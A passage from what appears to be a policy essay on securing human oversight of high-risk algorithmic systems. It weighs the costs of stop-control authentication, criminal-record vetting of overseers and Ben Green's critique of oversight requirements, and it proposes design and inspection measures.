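The lack of a record matters less for bribery than for technical attacks. A fraudster has the same motive to bribe an official whether or not software flagged his claim. It is less obvious who would want to disable the stop control of a tool that sorts job applications. The objection is therefore strongest against requiring expensive technical measures for systems that an attacker would gain little from compromising.

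A legislature could respond by starting with the cheap measures and the reporting duty, then reviewing the expensive ones after five years of reports. That would be a poor plan for a system if the first serious attack on it could kill many people, as with one that controls a fleet of vehicles. The possible harm there justifies some precautions before anyone has evidence of an attack.

### Locks that delay an urgent stop

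If an overseer needs 20 seconds to log in, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 278 metres before she can stop it. The same delay hardly matters at a welfare office that makes payments once a month. A single rule on how to authenticate stop commands would be too strict for the vehicle or too lax for the welfare office.

Where a false stop would do little harm, the provider can leave the stop control unlocked and lock only the restart, much as German law lets passengers stop a driverless vehicle. Where it would do more harm, the system could stop as soon as one overseer orders it and alert a second, who could reverse the decision. Both designs let an honest overseer act without waiting for approval.

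Emergencies also affect who may enter a control room. CIP-004 lets a company grant access without the usual training or authorisation in defined exceptional circumstances, but the current version has no such exception for background checks. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2023) concludes that, in certain emergencies, companies can't require these checks of first responders, such as firefighters, before letting them in.

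An intruder may fake an emergency to exploit an exception. An organisation can reduce this risk by recording each use of an exception and reviewing it afterwards. With that precaution, good design answers most of this objection, but it still holds for systems that have no safe state, where both a delayed stop and a false one can cause serious harm.

### Vetting that intrudes on workers

A criminal record check reveals private information and can keep people out of work for something they did years ago. An earlier version of the grid standard, reproduced in TIBCO's *CIP-004*, also let employers do more detailed reviews for critical jobs, within the limits of the law and existing union agreements.

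Vetting is also a weak test of who will take a bribe. Suppose 1,000 people apply to be overseers, 100 have a criminal record, and 10 would take a bribe, including 3 with a record. Rejecting everyone with a record would exclude 97 people who would not have taken a bribe. The share of applicants who would take one would fall only from 1% to about 0.8% (7 of the remaining 900).

An employer can improve these figures by considering only relevant convictions, such as fraud, and letting applicants explain them. But in the EU, a private employer may process data about convictions only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The word "suitability" in part 4 is probably too vague to meet this requirement. A legislature would have to specify which jobs justify a check, which convictions count and for how long.

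This objection is harder to answer than the others. For most high-risk systems, the employer could confirm the overseer's identity and rely on random assignment and the rechecking of decisions, which also guard against people with no criminal record. Criminal record checks are easier to justify for the few jobs in which one person could cause a disaster before anyone else noticed.

### Whether oversight is worth securing

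In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the evidence doesn't support relying on people to correct algorithms, because people often miss an algorithm's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. He concludes that oversight requirements give false assurance, help governments justify flawed systems, and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to frontline staff who have little real control.

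If Green is right, a law that secured oversight could make this worse. A minister could tell the public that the welfare office's reviewers are vetted, protected and equipped with a tamper-proof screen, as well as trained, even if those reviewers approve almost everything they see.

Securing oversight is also less valuable when the oversight is poor. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1,000 honest claims a year and the reviewers catch 30% of them, or 300. An intruder who made the review useless for a month would cause them to miss about 25 claims they would otherwise have caught. Preventing that attack would help about 25 families, while training that raised the reviewers' success rate to 40% would help 100 more each year than the reviewers help now. An office that could afford only one should choose the training.

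However, this calculation counts only the errors that overseers fail to catch, and not the damage that can be done with the powers the law gives them. Even if reviewers are bad at spotting mistakes, a bribed reviewer can reject correct flags, and someone with a stolen login can release false claims. An office that keeps ineffective reviewers gains little from their judgement and still gives attackers someone to corrupt. Green's evidence is therefore a reason to improve such reviewers' work or take powers away from them, but not to leave the powers they keep unprotected.

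Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This proposal is compatible with a security duty, and it makes sense for Green's review to come first, because an agency that decides against an algorithm has no oversight to secure.

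Inspectors who check only security could still give false assurance, because a secure screen doesn't show that the person watching it notices anything. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. An inspector could do the same here by slipping some wrong flags into Anna and Jonas's normal work and counting how many they reject.
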